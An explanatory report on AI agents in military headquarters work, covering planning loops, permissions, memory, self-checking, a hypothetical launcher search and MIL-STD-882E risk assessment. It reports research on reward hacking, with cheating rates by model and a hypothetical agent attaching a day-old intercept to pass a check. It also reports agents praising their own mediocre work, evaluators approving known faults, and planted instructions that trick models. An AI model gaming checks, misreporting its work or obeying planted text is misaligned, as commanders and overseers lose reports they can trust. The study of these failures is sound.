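*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual way of combining plans with actions, which is to prompt a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. At step *t* the model reads its context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), which lists everything it has observed and done so far, and chooses an action *a*ₜ. ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains all possible texts. A text from *L* is a thought, which changes nothing outside the agent but joins the context and so influences the next choice. In the launcher search, "the drone saw a timber lorry, so check the southern vehicle" is a thought, the search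 for radio intercepts that follows is an action, and the intercepts are an observation.

The results were mixed. When checking factual claims against Wikipedia, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the same model reasoning without looking anything up. On questions that required facts from several articles, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Yao and colleagues examined 200 runs by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none of ReAct's. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% when the model only reasoned. ReAct's errors included loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful and disrupted its reasoning.

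*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for why the method worked. Its experiments traced the gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and found that even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in both papers, and the loop is still in use. The criticism still matters to anyone who supervises an agent by reading its reasoning, because a sensible thought printed before an action does not prove that the thought led to the action.

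A plan can also be too detailed. In an experiment with agents that build software, Anthropic had one agent specify what the product should do but leave the technical steps open, since an error in a detailed plan would affect everything built on it. Without a planner, the building agent started work immediately and built a product with fewer features. In the search for the launcher, "check every vehicle within driving distance" would be more useful than a list of ten map squares if a lead turned out to be wrong.

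### Tools and permissions

A tool call consists of a name and an input, and the tool returns text. To request a drone, the model might write the name of the drone service, an area and a duration, and receive the reply "accepted, on station at 06:40". Anthropic's harness works the same way whether the other end is a computer, a phone or "a Pokémon emulator". This makes new tools easy to connect, but it also means that the model reads a weather report and redirects an aircraft through much the same kind of call, so people have to build the difference into the permissions.

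OpenAI distinguishes data tools, which read another system, from action tools, which change it. An agent can usually repeat a query without harm, but it may be unable to undo a message, an altered record or the movement of a unit. A drone request does both, because it gathers information but also moves an aircraft that the enemy may notice. If a headquarters classifies all sensor requests as reading, it will give the agent more authority than it intends.

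How reliably a permission holds depends on where it is enforced. An instruction to the model is weakest, because the model may misread it or lose it when the orchestrator shortens the context. A rule in the orchestrator is stronger, because it can hold every drone request until an officer approves it. A limit in the drone service itself is strongest, because it can reject requests from the agent's account even if the orchestrator fails. Anthropic applies the same principle to passwords and access tokens by keeping them outside the environment where the agent's code runs. The agent uses connections that other software has already unlocked, so malicious text that tricks the model still cannot make it reveal the passwords or tokens.

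Even a firm permission can be too broad. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reallocates units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a unit, so a tool that allows the first will allow the second unless somebody has limited it by unit, place and time. No list of limits will cover every dangerous combination, which is a good reason to require approval for whole classes of change, not just the cases somebody foresaw.

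### Memory

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the orchestrator gives it a memory by supplying earlier text again. The working context is everything the model receives at a given step, including the goal, the tool descriptions and recent results. Stored records, such as logs and notes, are outside the context and affect the model only when the orchestrator or a tool retrieves them.

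Long tasks produce more material than the context can hold, so the orchestrator has to drop or summarise older material, and nobody can be sure which details a later step will need. Anthropic therefore keeps a complete log of each session outside the context, where the agent can reread the original entries. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its perceived context limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this. An agent that ends a search early for such a reason could still write a report that implies the evidence is complete.

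A more serious problem is that an inference can later be mistaken for a fact. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the picture of a naval task group from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer cannot tell them apart, and neither can the agent when it reads its notes the next day.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) shows how this happens without an attacker. Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense conversations into stored facts for agents. Early in his sessions, someone mentioned that a user called Alice was an administrator. She later lost that role, but neither product received the conversation in which this came up. Both stored an unqualified statement that she had been promoted. An agent that handled her access requests then wrongly granted 69% of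 them with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When someone mentioned the loss of her role in the same session, both products updated the record and the agent granted none. Each percentage is based on only 16 requests, so the results show that the error can occur but give little indication of how common it is.

Kwon also varied the wording of the stored claim. The agents acted on a claim stated as fact whether or not it named a source, but adding "probably" prevented most of the wrong decisions. "Reportedly" had little effect on most models, which is a problem for intelligence work, where the word is a standard warning. Labelling the claim "unverified" helped with some models and had no effect on others. When told to distrust the memory, the agents referred every access decision to a person, even when the memory was right. In a small test with three models, the best remedy was to give the agents a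 reliable staff directory as a second source. They then refused the wrong requests and granted the right ones.

A false memory can also stop an agent from discovering its mistake. If an agent has noted that a tool "failed", it avoids the tool and never learns that the fault lasted only five minutes. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error. Their system stores several explanations, each with a probability *p*. New evidence of strength Δ raises that probability to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence of strength 0.5, for example, raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.8. The system achieved the best average results on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of simulated household tasks. The formula has a weakness for intelligence work because it treats each piece of evidence as independent, so two reports that repeat the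 same soldier's guess would raise the probability twice.

An agent's memory is also difficult to correct, because correcting a fact does not automatically correct the conclusions the agent has already stored from it (*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, 2026). *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested a system that records what each stored verdict depends on. The system was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks in the main test, but it could protect only verdicts whose reasons the agent had written down. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), recommends marking every memory with its source and time, and treating an observation differently from the agent's own reflection or a message from another agent. It describes this kind of record-keeping as underdeveloped.

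### Checking its own work

An agent has to check whether a step succeeded before it can decide what to do next. It can have the same model or a second model assess the result, or it can compare the result with an outside fact.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early agent that checks its own work. An evaluator scores a completed run, the model writes down what went wrong, and the note goes into memory for the next attempt. In a text game about household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. Without these notes, it often acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

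For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and ran them. On one benchmark this raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. On another the rate fell from 80% to 77% because the tests were poorer. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first benchmark. Shinn and colleagues then tried reflection without tests on 50 hard problems. The model solved 52% of them, compared with 60% without reflection and 68% with the complete method. Reflection helped when the model had a real test result to reflect on. Reflexion could also restart the game, but a headquarters cannot repeat the night the launcher moved.

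More recently, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models reviewed their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles where a model can check each condition separately, the review corrected about 66% of the errors and turned at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. The worst result came on difficult reasoning and expert questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but turned 13.25% from right to wrong. In the launcher search, checking whether coordinates are inside the search area resembles a logic puzzle, but judging whether a truck is a launcher does not.

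Checking its own work is hard for an agent partly because models overlook errors in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was an average of 64.5% lower when the mistake appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. The effect was much smaller with errors that models had made naturally, because they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these even when the errors appeared to come from someone else. Models therefore need new information to correct many real mistakes, as rereading the answer is not enough.

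A second model is a better checker if it is sufficiently different from the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much higher the share of correct answers was among those the checker accepted than among all answers. If a model is right 70% of the time and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the checker has added 15 percentage points. Models added least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked those of a model from another family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. A force that buys an agent and its checker from the same supplier may therefore get a weak check.

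Anthropic nevertheless got good results by having one Claude agent check another's output. Its agents tended to praise their own mediocre work, and Anthropic found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder self-critical. The evaluator read the code and also clicked through the running program as a user would. A single agent built a computer game that ignored the player's input, while the team of agents built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and Anthropic had to adjust the evaluator several times to stop this. With a stronger model, the evaluator became unnecessary for easier tasks.

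The running program provided outside evidence, which is the most dependable check. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise found that correction against external sources gave steadier results than correction by the model alone. Military agents will often have to do without such evidence, because the enemy deliberately hides facts and sending a drone to verify one takes time.

An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks. The estimates matched actual results best when the prompt told the model to look for bugs. Staff can run a classifier on thousands of labelled images and learn how often it is right when it gives a score of 0.82, but they have no comparable record for an agent that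 writes "high confidence" at the end of a search it has never done before.

### The launcher search in eight steps

In the following hypothetical example, the headquarters lets the agent search all databases and book one drone flight without asking for approval. The agent has no connection to the units that fire.

1. **Goal.** The duty officer types: "Find the launcher last seen near the river crossing and report its position." The agent plans to find the last sighting, work out where the truck could be, and check the candidates. A text generator could have written the same plan, and would then have stopped. A classifier cannot take a goal.

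2. **Reports.** The agent searches the database and finds a sighting from the previous evening. A text generator could have summarised that report if an officer had found and uploaded it, while a classifier would have had nothing to do until somebody supplied images.

3. **Memory.** The agent retrieves a note from an earlier watch: "River bridge closed to heavy vehicles." It removes the west bank from the search. The patrol had actually written that the bridge was "possibly damaged", and an earlier summary dropped the doubt. This is the wrong turn that the agent misses. A text generator might also have dropped the word "possibly", but it would not have redrawn a search area. A classifier has no notes to inherit.

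4. **Images.** The agent assumes that the crew drove for at most 90 minutes at 40 km/h before hiding the truck again, which gives 60 km by road. It runs the classifier over new satellite images of that area, east of the river only, and gets two candidates, with scores of 0.82 in the north and 0.74 in the south. The classifier does here exactly what it would do for a human analyst, except that an analyst would have chosen the images and might have included the west bank. A text generator could have done the arithmetic.

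5. **Drone.** The agent sends the drone to the northern candidate because of its higher score. The video shows a timber lorry, and the agent rejects the candidate. This is the wrong turn that it catches. A classifier might have recognised the lorry in the video but could not have sent the drone, and a text generator could only have recommended the flight.

6. **New plan.** The agent has used its one flight, so it searches the radio intercepts instead. It finds a short transmission two kilometres from the southern candidate. With a text generator, an officer would have had to think of the intercepts and paste them in. A classifier would still be showing both boxes with their original scores.

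7. **Self-check.** The agent asks whether two kinds of evidence support the southern position. An image and a transmission do, so it stops searching. A text generator could have made the same check on request, with the same material. The classifier's only comment on its own reliability is the score.

8. **Report.** The duty officer receives a position, the image, the intercept and an explanation of why the northern vehicle was ruled out. The report does not mention the bridge. A text generator could have written an equally good paragraph from the same evidence, but the officer would have gathered that evidence and known what was missing. A classifier would have left the officer to write the report.

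In this run the bridge was open and the launcher had crossed it. The vehicle in the south was a fuel truck with a radio.

The agent caught its mistake about the northern vehicle because the drone video contradicted the plan. Nothing contradicted the note about the bridge, because the agent had relied on it and not looked west. A second model reading the same context would probably have approved the report too. Human staffs also make this mistake, often dropping a "possibly" when one shift hands over to the next. But someone could have asked an officer why they had excluded the west bank, whereas the agent's reason was in its log, and nothing in the report gave anyone cause to open it. It would have helped to require that any stored statement excluding part of a search area have a second source or be mentioned in the report.

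### Several agents on one task

The headquarters could also divide the search among several agents. An orchestrator might give the images to one, the intercepts to another and the written reports to a third, then combine their answers. The agents can work at the same time, and each has a shorter context to manage. They usually report their results in ordinary language.

Language lets agents cooperate on problems for which nobody has written a rule. In an example from Davidovic, one part of a system sends the next the message "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area". The second part receives a radar speed of 45 mph and a camera speed of 38 mph, and infers that both sensors probably detected the same truck from different angles and with different delays. Older software would have needed a hand-written rule for that pair of sensors. If there were two trucks, however, the system would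 have mistakenly counted them as one.

Information can also go missing at each handover. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes messages that omit a condition or a unit of measurement, and agents that use two names for one object without noticing. For example, one agent may write a distance in kilometres as "60", and the agent that plans the flight may read it as miles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which poor coordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in such systems.

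Restrictions are especially easy to lose when one agent passes them to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens when an agent describes a firm stop, such as a missing approval, to the next agent. In one version, the message put a deadline or plan ahead of the stop. In another, it left the open approval for the next agent to settle. A model that audited the handovers found that information about the stop had been lost in 28.3% of 120 cases in each of these versions. It found no loss when the next stage received the restriction directly. For example, "Do not fly west of the river without approval" can reach the drone agent as "approval may be needed in the west" when another agent relays it.

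Longer chains make this worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied agents that passed on rules they had worked out, and found that most of the loss occurred when an agent wrote its summary from an earlier summary rather than from the evidence. A single agent that keeps updating its own summary has the same problem.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fixed format for handovers, so that software can check whether anything is missing. Anthropic's agents exchanged files and agreed before each stage what would count as finished, in one case using 27 criteria. A launcher report could have compulsory fields for position, time, source and certainty, and a link to the original image or intercept. It should also include a free-text line, because an observation such as "the driver seemed to be waiting for someone" may be the most useful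 part of the report but fits none of the fields.

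## Risk assessment for systems that act

A risk assessment of a classifier or a text generator can concentrate on the output, because the output has no effect until a person or another program uses it. An agent has already acted by the time it reports, so the assessment must also cover the steps it took, their order, and what each one used up or changed.

### False alarms and false statements

The share of a classifier's alerts that are correct depends on how rare the target is as well as how good the classifier is. Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers, and the classifier flags 95% of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles. It then flags 95 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so only 95 of its 293 alerts, or about 32%, are correct.

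If only ten of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, fewer than 5% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. In a supplier's test where half the vehicles were launchers, 98% would be. A buyer therefore needs to know how common launchers were in the test images before relying on the result.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. If analysts open every flagged image, the 198 false alarms take up some of their time. If an agent sends a drone to each one for half an hour, the false alarms take up 99 hours of flying. The classifier makes the same mistakes in both cases, so its error rate alone is not enough to estimate the harm.

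The risk with a text generator is that a reader believes a false statement. Even if each statement is 99% likely to be correct, a summary with 40 statements has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. The harm depends on whether the reader notices the error, which is hard to predict because an invented sighting reads as smoothly as a real one and officers use summaries to avoid reading the full reports. An officer who checks the original report can still catch the error.

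### How errors build up over fifty steps

An agent can base its next step on a false statement. If each step fails with probability *e*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time when tested one step at a time could therefore fail about 40% of 50-step tasks.

If a check repairs a share *r* of the errors, the probability that all steps succeed rises to (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. For the 50 steps, a check that repairs 80% of errors gives about 90%, and one that repairs 30% gives about 70%. A check can also introduce errors by changing steps that were right. If the first check also spoils one correct step in 200, the probability of success falls to about 71%, hardly better than with the second.

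A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues on this basis that small gains on short tests don't show that progress is slowing.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so each step has the same chance of failing whatever happened before, and that a check is equally likely to catch any error, whatever its cause. It also assumes that a single unrepaired error ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for errors such as a failed database query, which the agent can repeat.

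Ord applied a similar model to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by the time a human needs to do it and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive element. The tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The data came from the testing organisation METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a wider gap, with the 80% tasks between a sixth and a quarter as long. In 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate and concluded that the chance of failing in each further minute declines as a task goes on.

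Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such data cannot establish a decline either, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent fails 0.2% of steps in nine tasks out of ten and 8.2% of steps in the tenth. The average failure rate is still 1% per step, but the agent completes about 82% of 50-step tasks, compared with 60% if every task had the average rate. It almost never completes the hard tasks, which would be a problem for a headquarters if those were the tasks where the enemy had worked hardest to hide.

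Zhao also tested whether a step becomes harder when it is part of a longer task. In all four experiments, which used two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason not to use 99% accuracy on short tasks to predict performance on long ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also found that accuracy per step fell as steps accumulated, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

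Steps also differ in difficulty. In long puzzles, *LEAD* (2026) found errors concentrated on a few hard steps. For the launcher agent, the hard steps are more likely to be identifying vehicles than searching databases. A single average for the whole task would not reveal these steps, but an assessor who finds them can add a person or a better source there.

### Checks that miss the same errors

A repair rate of 80% is optimistic when the checker can only read the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had several models review them. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. If reviewers found an agent's errors at these rates and the agent repaired every error they found,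 the 50-step task would succeed about 75% of the time with the first pair of reviews and 80% with the second. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer as well as a different one.

Adding more checks may not help much. Under the independence assumption, a second check that also repairs 80% of errors would leave 4% of the original errors and raise the success rate from 90% to 98%. But if both checks catch the same 80% because both models lack the information needed to catch the rest, the success rate stays at 90%, even though two checks are on record. The false note about the river bridge would cause an error that both checks miss.

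Models share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose randomly among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match 33% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and another kind of AI judge. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

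### Evidence from long freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, product animations and data visualisations. The projects had taken professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators compared each result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

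The score has risen quickly since then. By July 2026 the best agent had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the improvement between October and July came from giving agents more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic that returned poor work for revision.

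The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful at tasks that take people longer. Current models can finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A headquarters therefore shouldn't assume that a short task is safe to hand over.

The index also gives an example of a shared blind spot. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. An evaluator had to open the model in design software to discover this, and current agents operate such software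 poorly, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

Military staff work is harder than these freelance projects. Each project came with a complete brief and only the files it needed, and the agent delivered its work once, without talking to the client or working in a team. A staff officer has to find the relevant reports among thousands, watch for false evidence planted by the enemy, ask the commander what an unclear order means, and adapt when another unit takes the drone.

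But the Remote Labor Index may understate what agents can do for a military staff, because it mostly tests visual and audio work, while staffs mainly read and write. In February 2026, the best score on the index was 4%, while the best model on GDPval, which consists mostly of research and writing tasks, matched or beat professionals on 74% of them. On APEX-Agents, which uses legal and financial tasks and adds irrelevant files, the best score was 30%. Neither GDPval nor APEX-Agents includes an enemy, but the irrelevant files make APEX-Agents somewhat closer to headquarters work than GDPval is.

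These scores measure how often agents fail, but a risk assessment must also consider the consequences of failure. A client can reject the file from a failed freelance project, but after a failed launcher search, the drone may be in the wrong place and the launcher may have fired.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the US Department of Defense's standard method for assessing whether equipment is safe. It rates hardware risks by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. The highest severity, "catastrophic", includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability ranges from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic mishap that is likely to happen at some point in an item's life is a high risk, while an improbable one is a medium risk.

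Software needs a different method, because engineers can seldom use the record of earlier programs to estimate how often a new one will fail. The standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has to produce an index from 1 to 5, in which 1 requires the most thorough examination.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
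|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
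| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4, safety tests are enough. The index measures how much work is necessary, not the level of risk. But if a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

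This method suits agents in one important respect, because a buyer can find out what an agent has permission to control, but nobody knows its failure rate on a task it has never done. The required analysis suits agents less well, because engineers can read the orchestrator's code, but most of an LLM's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that they cannot review line by line.

The Pentagon has known about this problem for years. The cover letter to a 2021 draft revision of MIL-STD-882E called the standard's guidance on AI "woefully lacking", as quoted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023). The letter explained that safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft included an unfinished criticality index for AI. The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E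 Change 1* (2023) amended the standard instead of replacing it. According to a later briefing published by the American defence-industry association NDIA, a working group was to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace it with a non-government one, or replace only parts of it.

### Where an agent that only recommends belongs

A targeting agent's recommendation about what to strike can lead to deaths, which makes it "safety-critical" information and points to category 3. A programme office might instead choose category 4, "influential", because targeting agents are officially labelled decision support. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. The table does have a cell combining category 4 with catastrophic severity, so the office could still argue for category 4.

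Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazard. An officer can be one of them if they open the images, intercepts and original reports, but not if they see only the agent's summary. A second model that reads the same notes does not qualify either. Without these safeguards, category 2 is the closest match, although its wording about displays better fits an alarm that requires an immediate, prearranged response. For catastrophic harm, moving from category 4 to category 2 changes the index from 3 to 1 and adds analysis of the design and code. A recommending agent should therefore count as category 4 only if its mistakes could not contribute to serious harm, and as category 3 only if the programme can name the independent safeguards.

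The launcher agent also books a drone, which gives it control over hardware. This function belongs in category 2 if the drone service can detect and reject an unsafe request in time, and in category 1 if nothing can. Losing a drone worth $200,000 would be a marginal mishap, so the index would be 3 in either case. The recommendation could therefore require more examination than the booking, even though only the booking controls hardware. A programme should classify each function of an agent separately, because a single category for the whole agent would hide this difference.

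The standard doesn't cover some of the risk, because it defines a mishap as *unintentional* death, injury or damage. If the agent overlooks the launcher and the enemy fires it, the enemy has caused the deaths intentionally. Half an hour of wasted drone time is not damage. A strike on a fuel truck that the agent has reported as a launcher is harder to classify, because the attack is deliberate but the choice of target is a mistake. A commander therefore needs a mission assessment as well as a safety assessment.

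The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk. The best is to remove the hazard through design, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered safety features, and adding warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Designing the agent without a connection to the units that fire removes a hazard. Requiring officers to read the agent's reports carefully is a procedure, so it ranks last even if it is called "human oversight".

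### Harm without a malfunction

An agent can cause harm even when every component works. CSIS describes a system that performs its task perfectly but does not detect that a change in the local situation has made the task a catastrophic mistake. Testing the classifier, the database and the drone service individually would not reveal this problem.

Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, presents a method that deals better with such cases. Mutuel works in the safety office of the U.S. Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which considered current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI. The method, system-theoretic process analysis, considers each action in its context and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For a drone request, they are:

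- **The agent does not request the drone when it should.** The launcher leaves while the agent is still reading reports.
- **It requests the drone when it should not.** The crew sees the aircraft and moves the launcher.
- **It requests the drone at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The flight uses up the only aircraft before the agent has searched the intercepts.
- **The flight lasts too long or ends too soon.** Another unit has to wait, or the drone leaves just before the truck comes out of its shed.

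For each unsafe action, the assessors then work out what could cause it, including orders, training and missing information as well as faulty software. This is close to what assessing an agent requires, because it starts with actions instead of components. But it works best when assessors can list the actions in advance, and an agent that combines tools in new ways will produce sequences that nobody has listed. Mutuel describes the method as a way forward but not a complete solution.

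Reporting rules may follow the same approach. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft scheme for the Pentagon that would record an incident whenever an AI system operates outside approved guardrails or causes unintended harm. Under this scheme, an agent's unauthorised drone request would be an incident even if the flight found the launcher.

### The launcher task in three versions

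Six factors show how the risk differs between kinds of AI. As before, the agent is permitted to search freely and make one drone flight.

| Factor | Classifier | Text generator | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Labels the images it receives | Answers a prompt | Chooses its searches and books one flight |
| Tools | None | None | Databases, classifier, drone service |
| Data reach | Images that staff select | Reports that an officer uploads | All the headquarters' databases, and notes from earlier watches |
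| Reversibility | An analyst can discard a label | An officer can discard the text | It can repeat a search but cannot undo a flight |
| Duration | A fraction of a second per image | Seconds or minutes | Minutes or hours, possibly with nobody watching |
| Links to other agents | None | None | None at first, but later agents may read its notes |

Authority and reversibility matter most, because they determine the worst the agent can do before a person intervenes. If the headquarters took away the agent's authority over the drone flight, the worst direct result would be a misleading report, as with the text generator, although the officer would know less about how the evidence was chosen. If it connected the agent to a missile battery, one wrong step could kill people, even though the model and its error rate would be the same.

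The other factors mainly affect how likely an error is and how far it spreads. An agent with access to more data has more ways to check a sighting, but it also encounters more outdated notes and more material that an enemy could have planted. During a long task, information can become outdated. A launcher's position may be correct at 06:00 but useless by 06:40 because the launcher has moved. Links to other agents can turn one mistake into several, especially if the warning "unconfirmed" is lost when a report is passed between them.

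How easily an action can be reversed also changes as it proceeds. The headquarters can cancel a drone request without losing anything before take-off. After that, it loses flying time, and if the launcher's crew sees the drone and drives away, recalling the drone will not bring the launcher back. The best time for approval is therefore just before an action becomes hard to undo. In a 50-step search with one flight, this means interrupting the officer once instead of 50 times. The officer must then see the evidence that led to the request, including what the agent excluded. Otherwise, the officer will be checking only the last step of a search that may have gone wrong much earlier.

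### Whether agents could reduce risk

An agent's error rate means little without a comparison with the staff who would otherwise do the work. People also misread reports, forget doubts and make more mistakes when they are tired. An agent that fails 10% of the time could still make a headquarters safer if its tired staff fail 20% of the time.

An agent could also check more sources than a staff has time for. An analyst would take about 49 hours to look for radio intercepts near each of the classifier's 293 alerts, at ten minutes each, so a night shift would probably check only the highest scores, while agents could check them all. Suppose they find a suspicious transmission near 60% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles. Keeping only those alerts leaves 57 launchers and about ten other vehicles, so roughly 85% of the alerts are right instead of 32%. The agents should keep the alerts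 without a suspicious transmission, which include the other 38 launchers, on a second list, since radio silence does not prove that a vehicle is harmless.

The improvement depends on the two sources being independent. If half of the 198 falsely flagged vehicles were decoys with transmitters, more than 100 of them would pass the second check, and the share of correct alerts would fall to about 35%. An agent that treated a match between image and intercept as strong evidence would then be more confident but hardly more accurate. The same decoys could fool human analysts, but they would check fewer vehicles and produce fewer wrong reports in one night.

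There is little evidence so far about which effect is larger in military use, and Army Cyber Command has given no error rates for its agents or its analysts. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 is more willing than its predecessors to question inherited conclusions, which would have helped with the note about the bridge, but this is a supplier's claim about its own product and concerns software engineering.

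Most of the possible benefit comes from searching, which an agent can do without permission to move anything. A headquarters could let agents check all 293 alerts but require an officer to approve each drone flight. It would get nearly all the extra checking and lose only the time each approval takes. A launcher that leaves within minutes of firing could escape during that delay, so the headquarters also has to consider how long the officer usually takes to answer.

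## What experiments show about agents that break rules, are deceived or escalate

The risk calculations covered accidental failures, such as misreading an image. An agent may also break its instructions to reach its goal, obey an instruction that an enemy has planted in a document, or choose more force than its commander wants. Researchers have tested for all three, mostly with commercial models and outside any military system.

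### Goals reached by forbidden means

Suppose the launcher agent may report a position only if an image and a radio intercept both support it. It has the image but no intercept, so it attaches a transmission from the day before, and the software accepts the report. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a check on its work while defeating the purpose of the check. The term comes from a training method that gives a model a numerical reward for good results, but it now covers any cheating of this kind.

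How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact version behind a military agent matters a great deal, because GenAI.mil offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whose makers produced both the best and the worst of these results.

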